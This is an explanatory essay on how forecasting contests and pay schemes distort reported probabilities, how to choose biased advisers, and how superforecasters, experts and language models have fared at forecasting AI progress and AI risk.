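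On questions about rare dangers, the same incentive pushes forecasts towards zero. Someone who believes that the chance of a disaster is 3%, and expects her rival to say 2%, has a 97% chance of winning if she says 1% and a 3% chance if she is honest. A user who should act when the risk is above 2.5% would wrongly wait if he relied on her forecast of 1%. In a large contest, the incentive can also push the other way. If 200 entrants all say 0%, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize, but an entrant who switched to any higher forecast would have a 3% chance, because she would win alone if the disaster happened. A large contest can therefore reward forecasts that are far too high as well as forecasts that are too low.

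Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict US college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, rather than the most accurate one.

Forecasters have less to gain by exaggerating when they are ranked on more questions. If the true chance is 80% on every question, then after 173 independent questions a forecaster who always says 80% has about a 95% chance of beating one who always says 90%. But a forecaster who thinks she is behind, or who faces hundreds of equally good rivals, still has a reason to gamble.

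Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some false report must sometimes do as well as the true one. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of winning is

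1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. Her chance of winning rises in a straight line with her own proper score, and she can't affect the rest of the formula, so she does best by being honest. In the example, saying 80% gives her a 50.5% chance of the prize and saying 95% gives her 49.4%.

Those figures also show that the lottery only weakly favors the better forecaster. If she is right that the chance is 80%, she is the better forecaster, yet she wins barely more than half the time. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest reporting picks the better one more often. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time.

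A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, it becomes almost certain to pick the best forecaster, and forecasters still do best by being honest if they believe the questions are unrelated. But it can require a great many questions. In the contest between 80% and 90%, it would need about 27,000 to pick the better forecaster 95% of the time, compared with 173 for a simple comparison of honest scores.

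An organiser could avoid the problem by paying every forecaster according to her score, but Witkowski and colleagues note that organisers prefer one large prize because it attracts more attention and involves fewer payments. They also cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which exaggeration helps the organiser, because a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. A user who follows a single forecaster doesn't get this benefit. Witkowski and colleagues reply to the model that better ways of combining forecasts beat simple averages and can make use of honest reports.

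### Paying forecasters who have a stake in the decision

Forecasters may also misreport their beliefs to influence what the user does. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a company's strategy officer who asks a division head to estimate the demand for a new product. Suppose the officer will fund development if the chance of high demand is above 40%. The division head believes it is 30%, but she values the influence she would gain from the funding at $20,000.

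The company might offer her a bonus of $10,000 × (1 − her Brier score). If she says 41% instead of 30%, her expected bonus falls by $10,000 × 0.11², or $121, but she gains $20,000 from the funding. The bonus is proper, but it hardly discourages the small lie she needs when her belief is near the threshold.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which takes the forecaster's stake out of her pay:

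payment = proper score − the benefit she gets from the decision that her forecast leads to.

Here the company would deduct $20,000 if it funded the project. This would cancel the value of the influence, leaving her with only her bonus, so she would do best by saying 30%. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form. She might refuse a contract that could leave her owing money, but the company can add $20,000 to all her payments without changing her incentives. In effect, it would then pay her $20,000 whenever it turned the project down.

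It is hard for the company to know what her stake is worth. If it underestimates the stake by $100, she can still gain by overstating the chance by up to 10 percentage points, because a lie of that size costs her $10,000 × 0.1² = $100. Boutilier derives general limits on how large such lies can be and how much harm they can do. He also shows that the score needs to penalise lies steeply only near the points where the decision changes, so the company should put most of the score's weight on thresholds around 40%.

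Blame also gives a forecaster a stake in the decision. Suppose she gets 50 times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm. She would like the user to act whenever the chance is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the user's threshold is 10% and she believes the chance is 5%, she has a reason to say 11% so that the user will act. A compensation rule would pay her extra after a miss, as insurance against the blame. It may be simpler to blame her in proportion to the user's regret. At a 10% threshold, a miss is nine times as bad for the user as a false alarm, so if she gets nine times as much blame for a miss, she and the user will want the same decisions.

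### Why a biased adviser can be worth more than a neutral one

A user can't always remove a forecaster's bias by paying him, but she may not need to. In 1985 the political scientist Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker should sometimes choose advice biased towards what she already thinks, even if it is no cheaper than other advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. An adviser who recommends against his known bias alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

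The table illustrates the argument using error rates from an experiment in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018). A bridge owner believes there is a 20% chance that her bridge is dangerous, and she has to decide whether to close it. She can ask one adviser, who will say "safe" or "dangerous". The last two columns give her average regret per 1,000 such decisions, with the loss that closure prevents set to 1. They assume that she ignores an adviser when doing so lowers her average regret.

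| Adviser | Says "dangerous" if it is dangerous | Says "dangerous" if it is safe | Regret at a 50% threshold | Regret at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent | 70% | 0% | 30 | 40 |
| Neutral | 85% | 15% | 75 | 34.5 |
| Alarmist | 100% | 30% | 100 | 12 |
| None | – | – | 100 | 40 |

At a 50% threshold, the owner would keep the bridge open without advice. The complacent adviser is the most useful to her because he never calls a safe bridge dangerous, so when he says "dangerous", she can be certain it is. The alarmist is useless to her because she keeps the bridge open whatever he says. Even after he says "dangerous", the chance of danger is only 45%.

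At a 5% threshold, the ranking reverses, and only the alarmist's advice is useful. The owner would close the bridge without advice, so only the word "safe" could change her mind. That word is conclusive when it comes from the alarmist, but the complacent adviser's "safe" still leaves a 7% chance of danger, so she would close the bridge anyway.

In this example, the neutral adviser is never better than both of the others. If the owner follows whichever adviser she asks, her regret with the neutral one is always halfway between her regret with the other two. All three are equal only at a threshold of 20%, which is also her initial estimate of the danger. Someone who fears a miss far more than a false alarm should therefore prefer an adviser known to be alarmist, and give his advice the most weight when he isn't alarmed.

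The result makes more sense if "biased" means "having the same leaning as the user". Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, explain it as delegation. An adviser sees detailed evidence and reduces it to one word. A user who acts on that word lets the adviser decide, so she wants an adviser who would choose the same word she would have chosen from the same evidence.

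Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, put this into a formula. A policy-maker gains p + ε from a project, where p is her known liking for it and ε is an unknown amount equally likely to be anything from −t to t. An adviser whose own liking is a sees ε and recommends the project if a + ε is positive. If she follows him, her expected gain is

[p(t + a) + (t² − a²)/2] / (2t),

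which is largest when a = p. Take t = 10 and p = 6. With no advice, she goes ahead and expects to gain 6. If she followed a neutral adviser (a = 0), she would expect only 5.5, so she ignores him. An adviser who likes the project as much as she does raises her expected gain to 6.4, because he objects only when ε is below −6, and then she really should cancel.

Gentzkow and colleagues note that an adviser who distorts what he knows is never more useful than one who passes it on truthfully. The complacent and alarmist advisers do well only because the neutral one makes just as many errors in total. An adviser who gave an accurate probability would be better than one who gave only a one-word answer, whether complacent or alarmist.

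Better information can also make up for an adviser's leaning the wrong way. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, an experiment on how people choose information, each source reports the truth if it knows it and its favourite answer otherwise. The complacent adviser in the table behaves like a source that knows the truth 70% of the time. At a 50% threshold, the alarmist would have to know it more than 92.5% of the time to be the better choice. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a sympathetic adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first consult only the informed adviser, to keep him truthful, and later consult only the sympathetic one.

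The form the bias takes also matters. Suppose two advisers never say anything false but sometimes stay silent. The first proves danger in 70% of dangerous cases and safety in 30% of safe ones, while the second's rates are 30% and 70%. If the owner closes the bridge only when the chance of danger exceeds 50%, she keeps it open when she hears nothing. She then errs 6% of the time with the first adviser and 14% with the second. She should choose the first, whose bias runs against her default, because he is more likely to find evidence that would change her mind. If her threshold is 5%, she closes the bridge when she hears nothing, so she should choose the second.

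People find these choices hard. Charness and colleagues had 344 participants choose advisers in both kinds of problem, with money at stake. Participants who always picked the adviser biased toward their own view were as common as those who chose correctly. Yet choosing the right adviser improved accuracy about seven times as much as choosing the wrong one. When one adviser was plainly better, 89% of choices were correct, so most participants had understood the task.

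### When a heeded warning looks like a false alarm

Grace and Hugo forecast the chance that each of 1,000 boilers will fail this year. Grace gives 100 of them a 20% chance and the other 900 a 1% chance, and she is right about both groups. Hugo gives every boiler 1%. The owner's threshold for repairs is 5%, so she repairs the 100 boilers that Grace rated at 20%, and the repairs prevent every failure among them.

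| | If nobody had made repairs | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among Grace's 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Failures among the other 900 | 9 | 9 |
| Grace's detection rate | 69% | 0% |
| Grace's Brier score | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Hugo's Brier score | 0.029 | 0.009 |

On the record, Grace raised 100 false alarms, missed every failure and has a worse Brier score than Hugo, although her forecasts prevented 20 failures. Leaving out the repaired boilers doesn't solve the problem, because Grace and Hugo gave all the others the same 1%. They would tie, and the comparison would omit the only boilers she knew more about than he did. The same problem arises whenever a decision based on a forecast prevents anyone from seeing whether the forecast was right. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

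If the owner pays Grace by her recorded Brier score, Grace also has a reason to misreport. When she honestly gives a boiler a 1% chance of failing, her expected penalty is 0.0099. If she says 5.1%, the owner repairs the boiler, it doesn't fail, and her penalty is 0.0026. She would therefore do best to say 5.1% for all 1,000 boilers, and the owner would repair every one.

### Scoring forecasts about options that nobody takes

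Forecasters can also exploit the scoring if the owner asks for two forecasts, the chance of failure with a repair and the chance without one, and scores whichever applies. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, consider a television channel that has to choose one of two shows for a slot and asks an expert how likely each is to reach ten million viewers. Suppose she believes that show X has a 50% chance and show Y has 10%. If she is honest, the channel airs X, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says 5% for X and 10% for Y, the channel airs Y, her expected score improves to 0.09, and the channel never finds out that she lied about X.

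The Brier score fails here because it rewards the expert for steering the channel towards an easily predicted result. A different score, which Chen and Kash credit to Othman and Sandholm, fixes this when the channel always airs the show with the higher forecast. The expert receives 2P − P² if the aired show succeeds and loses P² if it fails, where P is her forecast for that show. If she forecasts honestly, her expected score is P², which is 0.25 for X and 0.01 for Y, so she wants the better show to air.

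She still has no reason to be careful about Y, as long as she rates it below X. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no score can make honesty about all the options strictly better than lying.

Chen and Kash show that occasional randomisation removes the obstacle. Suppose the channel airs the show with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other show 5%. It scores the expert only on the show that airs, but divides the score by that show's chance of airing, so a score for the unlikely show is multiplied by 20. The larger weight offsets the lower chance of being scored, so the expert expects the same total as if both shows had aired. With any strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, she then does best on average only by forecasting both honestly.

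In the example, randomising lowers the channel's chance of a success by 2 percentage points (5% of the gap between 50% and 10%). The channel also has to go through with airing Y after hearing that X is better, and the expert's pay depends heavily on rare draws. Cutting the chance of airing the worse show to 1% would reduce the channel's loss but raise the multiplier to 100.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a firm can learn from an expert if it always follows her recommendation and won't randomise. They conclude that the firm can reward her for recommending the best action and for saying how much value to expect from it, but not for predicting anything else about the outcome. If it also paid her for predicting, say, how variable the results would be, she might recommend a worse action with more predictable results.

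They prove that every score that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the firm's results. Once she owns shares, she wants the firm to do well. If each extra share costs more than the last, she buys until the price reaches what she thinks a share is worth, so the number she buys reveals that value. Under the television score, an expert who says 50% is in effect paying 0.25 for one share, which pays 1 if the show succeeds. With several experts, the firm must also stop them from betting against its results, because an expert who had done so would profit from giving bad advice.

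Shares suit someone who mainly needs good decisions, but they don't always reveal the size of a danger. In the cost-loss model, an expert who recommends waiting reveals the probability p through the expected loss, pL. If she recommends the precaution, the result is a cost of C whatever p is, so her pay gives her no reason to say whether the danger was 6% or 60%, and the user can't check.

### Recovering what the precautions hid

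The boilers' owner can still learn a good deal about Grace without knowing exactly how many of the repaired boilers would have failed. Grace and Hugo disagreed only about those 100, so with a 5% threshold, following Grace was cheaper if more than five of them would have failed.

One clue is how many of the unrepaired boilers failed. If about 29 in 1,000 failed in earlier years, before anyone acted on forecasts, and only 9 failed this year, the repairs probably prevented about 20 failures. Repairing 100 boilers at random would have left about 26 failures among the other 900. This comparison works only if the boilers and their use have not otherwise changed. The owner could also have an engineer inspect the parts removed from each repaired boiler and judge which were about to fail, preferably without knowing what Grace had said.

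The most direct method is to leave some warned cases alone. Suppose the owner chooses 10 of Grace's 100 boilers at random and doesn't repair them. If Grace is right, about two will fail. Each of the ten represents ten boilers, so two failures give an estimate of 20 for the whole group if none were repaired. Chen and Kash use the same correction for the expert's pay. Leaving the ten unrepaired costs the owner an expected 1.5 times the loss from one failure, after subtracting what she saves on repairs. With only ten boilers, though, there is an 11% chance that none fails even if Grace is right, and a 60% chance if the true risk is only 5%.

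Nobody would leave a random tenth of dangerous dams unrepaired to check an engineer's forecasts. For dangers like this, the user has to rely on inspections and on the failure rate from before anyone took precautions. If the disaster has never happened, there is no earlier rate to use.

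## Who has forecast AI progress and AI risk well, and for which decisions?

There is no record of how often advanced AI causes catastrophes, so a user who fears one has to judge forecasters by their answers to other questions. The best record for this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions.

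Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts of what AI might cause.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

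The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and four months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave other explanations, such as slow written discussions and teams full of anonymous usernames. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

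Neither median represents a whole profession. The experts' extinction figure comes from 29 people. Of the tournament's experts of all kinds, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Question wording can also change the answers. When the institute surveyed the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament had not tested this.

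### The first 38 answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. A sample of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The most and least accurate of the other groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

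Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But someone who always predicts no change never warns anybody of danger.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. A user who needs ordinary short-run forecasts should therefore focus more on asking several people than on whether they are experts or superforecasters, and should check their median forecast against the trend.

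The groups did differ on particular subjects. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
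| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

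In all six cases, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. Rapid change came in AI but not in climate technology, so the same tendency helped the experts in one field and hurt them in the other. (Different experts answered the two sets of questions, so this may be a coincidence.)

Suppose that in 2022 a company was considering a plant that would pay for itself only if hydrogen cost less than $4 in 2024, and that it should build the plant if the chance of such a price was above 50%. The company would have built the plant and lost money if it had relied on the experts' median forecast of $3.50, but would have waited if it had relied on the superforecasters' median of $4.50.

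### How much the olympiad result should count

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Suppose that in 2022 the organisers of an online mathematics competition could have spent $50,000 to prevent a $1 million loss from AI of this level. The protection was worth buying if the probability of such AI was above 5%. The organisers would have paid for it if they had followed the experts, who gave a probability of 8.6%, but not if they had followed the superforecasters, who gave 2.3%. Following the superforecasters would therefore have cost them $950,000 more.

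But only users with thresholds between 2.3% and 8.6% would have acted differently. At a threshold of 1%, both forecasts justify the precaution, and at 20% neither does. The next table repeats the calculation for all four AI results, treating each as a yes-or-no question about whether AI would do that well. All four happened, so the only possible errors are misses.

| Decision threshold | Misses when following superforecasters | Misses when following experts |
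|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | 3 | 1 |
| 30% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |

The two groups would score the same on the share of forecasts they got right, because neither gave any of these results a probability above 50%.

One event can't show who forecasts better, since someone who gives 99% to every prediction about AI would have beaten both groups on this one. The olympiad result multiplies the odds that the experts are better by 3.7, the ratio of their 8.6% forecast to the other group's 2.3%. A failure by the AI systems would have divided those odds by only 1.07. Even if the experts' 8.6% was exactly right, it would take about 57 independent questions with similar forecasts to reach odds of 20 to 1 in their favour.

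Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results gives 65 to 1, but the four are far from independent, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.8, they would provide as much evidence as about 1.2 independent questions, and the odds would be between 3 and 4 to 1. Counting only these four also favours the experts, since the groups did equally well over all 38 questions.

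### When the gap between extinction estimates matters

The two estimates of extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, likewise lead to different actions only for users with thresholds between them. Here the threshold depends on how much of the risk a precaution would remove. Suppose a country of 50 million people values each life at $10 million. Losing everyone in it would then be a loss of $500 trillion, even if the government ignores foreigners and future generations. A safety programme that removes 1% of the extinction risk is worth

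1% × $500 trillion × probability of extinction,

which is $19 billion with the superforecasters' estimate and $150 billion with the experts'. A programme that costs $5 billion is worth having on either estimate, and one that costs $200 billion is worth having on neither. The government has to decide whom to believe only if the cost is between $19 billion and $150 billion.

The decision also depends on whether the programme would remove 1% of the risk. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, that tenfold uncertainty is larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups' extinction estimates, and neither estimate helps to reduce it.

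For some decisions, the gap hardly matters. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% versus 2.13%). Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when the institute asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion as if nobody was yet spending anything.

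### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to collect forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The experts include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Their forecasts differed little by profession. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. A user therefore has little reason so far to prefer one profession over another.

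Experts still seem to underestimate short-run AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from GPT-5.2 solving five problems when the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two.

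A similar thing happened in the spring of 2026 with forecasts of the time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. For 80% success, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that by May 8, before the survey had closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

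Superforecasters also expected a time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. A user who had concluded from the 2022 tournament that superforecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress would have shifted their forecasts even earlier, and so further from the experts'.

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

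A median date is the wrong number for a cautious user to plan around. The experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI would come by 2039, if it comes this century. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that it comes this century gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. A government that should start preparing when this chance exceeds 10% should therefore start now, even though the median date is more than two decades away.

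Such dates also move a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, describes two surveys of AI researchers a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between them, to 2047. Changes in wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The three-year gap between the panel's experts and superforecasters is therefore no reason to prefer either group.

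Users should also check that a reported percentage is a probability. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was closest to reality. An expert who was certain that rapid progress would not happen, but expected 23% of the panel to think it had, would have given the same answer. Readers noticed the mistake and the institute corrected its report. A user who had acted because the original figure exceeded her 20% threshold would have mistaken a predicted share of votes for a probability.

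### Forecasts that ran too fast, and scenarios

Some people have overestimated AI progress. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the best model on METR's tests could reliably complete only software tasks that take a person up to an hour and a half, so he was too early, at least about programmers. He gave no probability for 2025, so nobody can calculate how bad the forecast was.

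Other company leaders' forecasts have not reached their deadlines yet. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In the same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Both men run companies that may gain if investors expect fast progress.

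Overestimating the speed of AI progress does little harm when the precaution it prompts is easy to take. A school that rewrites its exams two years early wastes some work, but one that relied on a forecast ten years too slow might have to throw out its exam results. For a company that would close a department and lose its trained staff, acting too early could be the worse mistake.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is harder to grade. It describes how AI might take over AI research and far surpass people in about 2027. A story with this much detail is unlikely to come true in full, even if each part is a good forecast. Ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all happening. A fair grader would check each dated claim separately, or compare the measured pace of progress with the pace in the story.

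A user needs a probability to compare with her threshold, so the forecasters' numerical forecasts are more useful to her than a story without one. Their original model relied on METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that their expected dates have become slightly earlier. This suggests that they don't think progress has stalled, but the revision doesn't measure how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

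### Language models against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025) contrasts two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, known for his election models, said 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two.

Cowen's guess already looks much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville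 (2026) withdrew his year-old view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The bots were 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind in the summer. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the professionals may still be moderately ahead or already behind. The choice of bots matters, since a team of all 274 was 12 points behind.

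Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that improving models are being compared with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that most questions resolved so far are short-range. Both objections are fair, despite the company's obvious interest. The first does not apply to Wilson's comparison, in which people and bots competed in the same season. The second matters more to anyone worried about AI risk, because skill at predicting next month's events may not extend to forecasts for 2100.

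When a prediction market already has a price for an event, forecasts from people or models may add little. *The copier line* tested 527 sets of ForecastBench forecasts against the market prices that the forecasters could see. None of the sets, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price.

Models are most useful for short-run questions that have no prediction market. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. If better forecasts would save a user only a few hundred dollars, she should use a model even if the superforecasters are slightly more accurate.

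Models are less proven on conditional questions, such as how many accidents a safety law would prevent. Anyone choosing a precaution needs that kind of forecast. The institute found around late 2025 that models did significantly worse on such questions. A year later, the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought models were still worse than top superforecasters.

These contests also mix questions about AI with questions about politics, economics and other subjects. One Metaculus Cup question, for instance, was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data-centre development. An average score across such questions can't show whether models or people are better at forecasting AI in particular, or at distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

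### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

Forecasting an AI disaster requires judging both what AI will be able to do and what harm will follow. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study of the danger that language models could help people cause epidemics. Tests of a model's biological knowledge can show within a few years whether forecasters were right about its abilities, but it takes much longer to learn whether they were right about the harm. If a new ability raised the annual chance of a man-made epidemic from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, there would still be a 90% chance of a decade without one, so forecasters who had denied any increase would probably look right.

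Because estimates of harm from AI are so hard to check, people may be inclined to judge them by the forecasters' record on AI progress. By that reasoning, superforecasters probably underestimate the risk, because they underestimated progress.

Their own answers partly support this. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked 78 of the superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. They gave 3% for extinction by 2200, so faster progress might raise the 2100 figure further by leaving more time for something to go wrong. If AGI came in the 2030s, it would have at least 60 years to cause extinction before 2100, and their answers suggest a risk between 1% and 3%.

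Both errors might also come from assuming that the world usually changes slowly. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of discussion. The sceptics tended to start from this assumption. It works well on most forecasting questions, as the no-change rule did in the tournament, but it would make forecasts too low for both rapid progress and an unprecedented disaster.

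The same project produced the best evidence against the inference. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Yet the groups almost agreed about progress. The worried group gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. Doubt that powerful AI would come therefore does not explain why the sceptics thought the risk was low.

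They did disagree about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The institute identified four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A record of underestimating progress is evidence mainly about the first. Learning the answer to one of the best questions the groups could find that would be settled by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between them, on average.

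The 2022 tournament results also show that little of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% among those who answered without assuming AGI by 2070, and 6% among the 23 who answered with that assumption. The experts' estimate was nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

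Nor does expecting more from AI necessarily make people more pessimistic. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the expert panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. In the spring survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. (A person can expect this and still fear a small chance of extinction.)

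In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. This is weaker evidence than it seems against trusting accurate short-run forecasters on long-run risk, because only some of the questions were about AI and luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions. If luck accounted for 80% of the differences in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.13, which a study of 169 people would fail to detect more often than not. But the result does mean that users can't yet rely on short-run accuracy to choose between a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10%.

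A user who accepts that superforecasters underestimated progress therefore has a reason to raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% or somewhat more, though not to 20%. This correction would change her decision if her threshold is 0.5%, but not if it is 5%.

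## How could AI risk assessors be ranked by the value of their assessments?

Before releasing a new model, an AI company has to decide whether to go ahead, wait, or add safeguards first. It relies mainly on its own staff to judge the danger. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "system card" with each new model and, less often, a longer risk report. Outside groups such as METR test models and review the companies' reports, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests. Companies have published frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the response to each, such as pausing deployment or tightening security.

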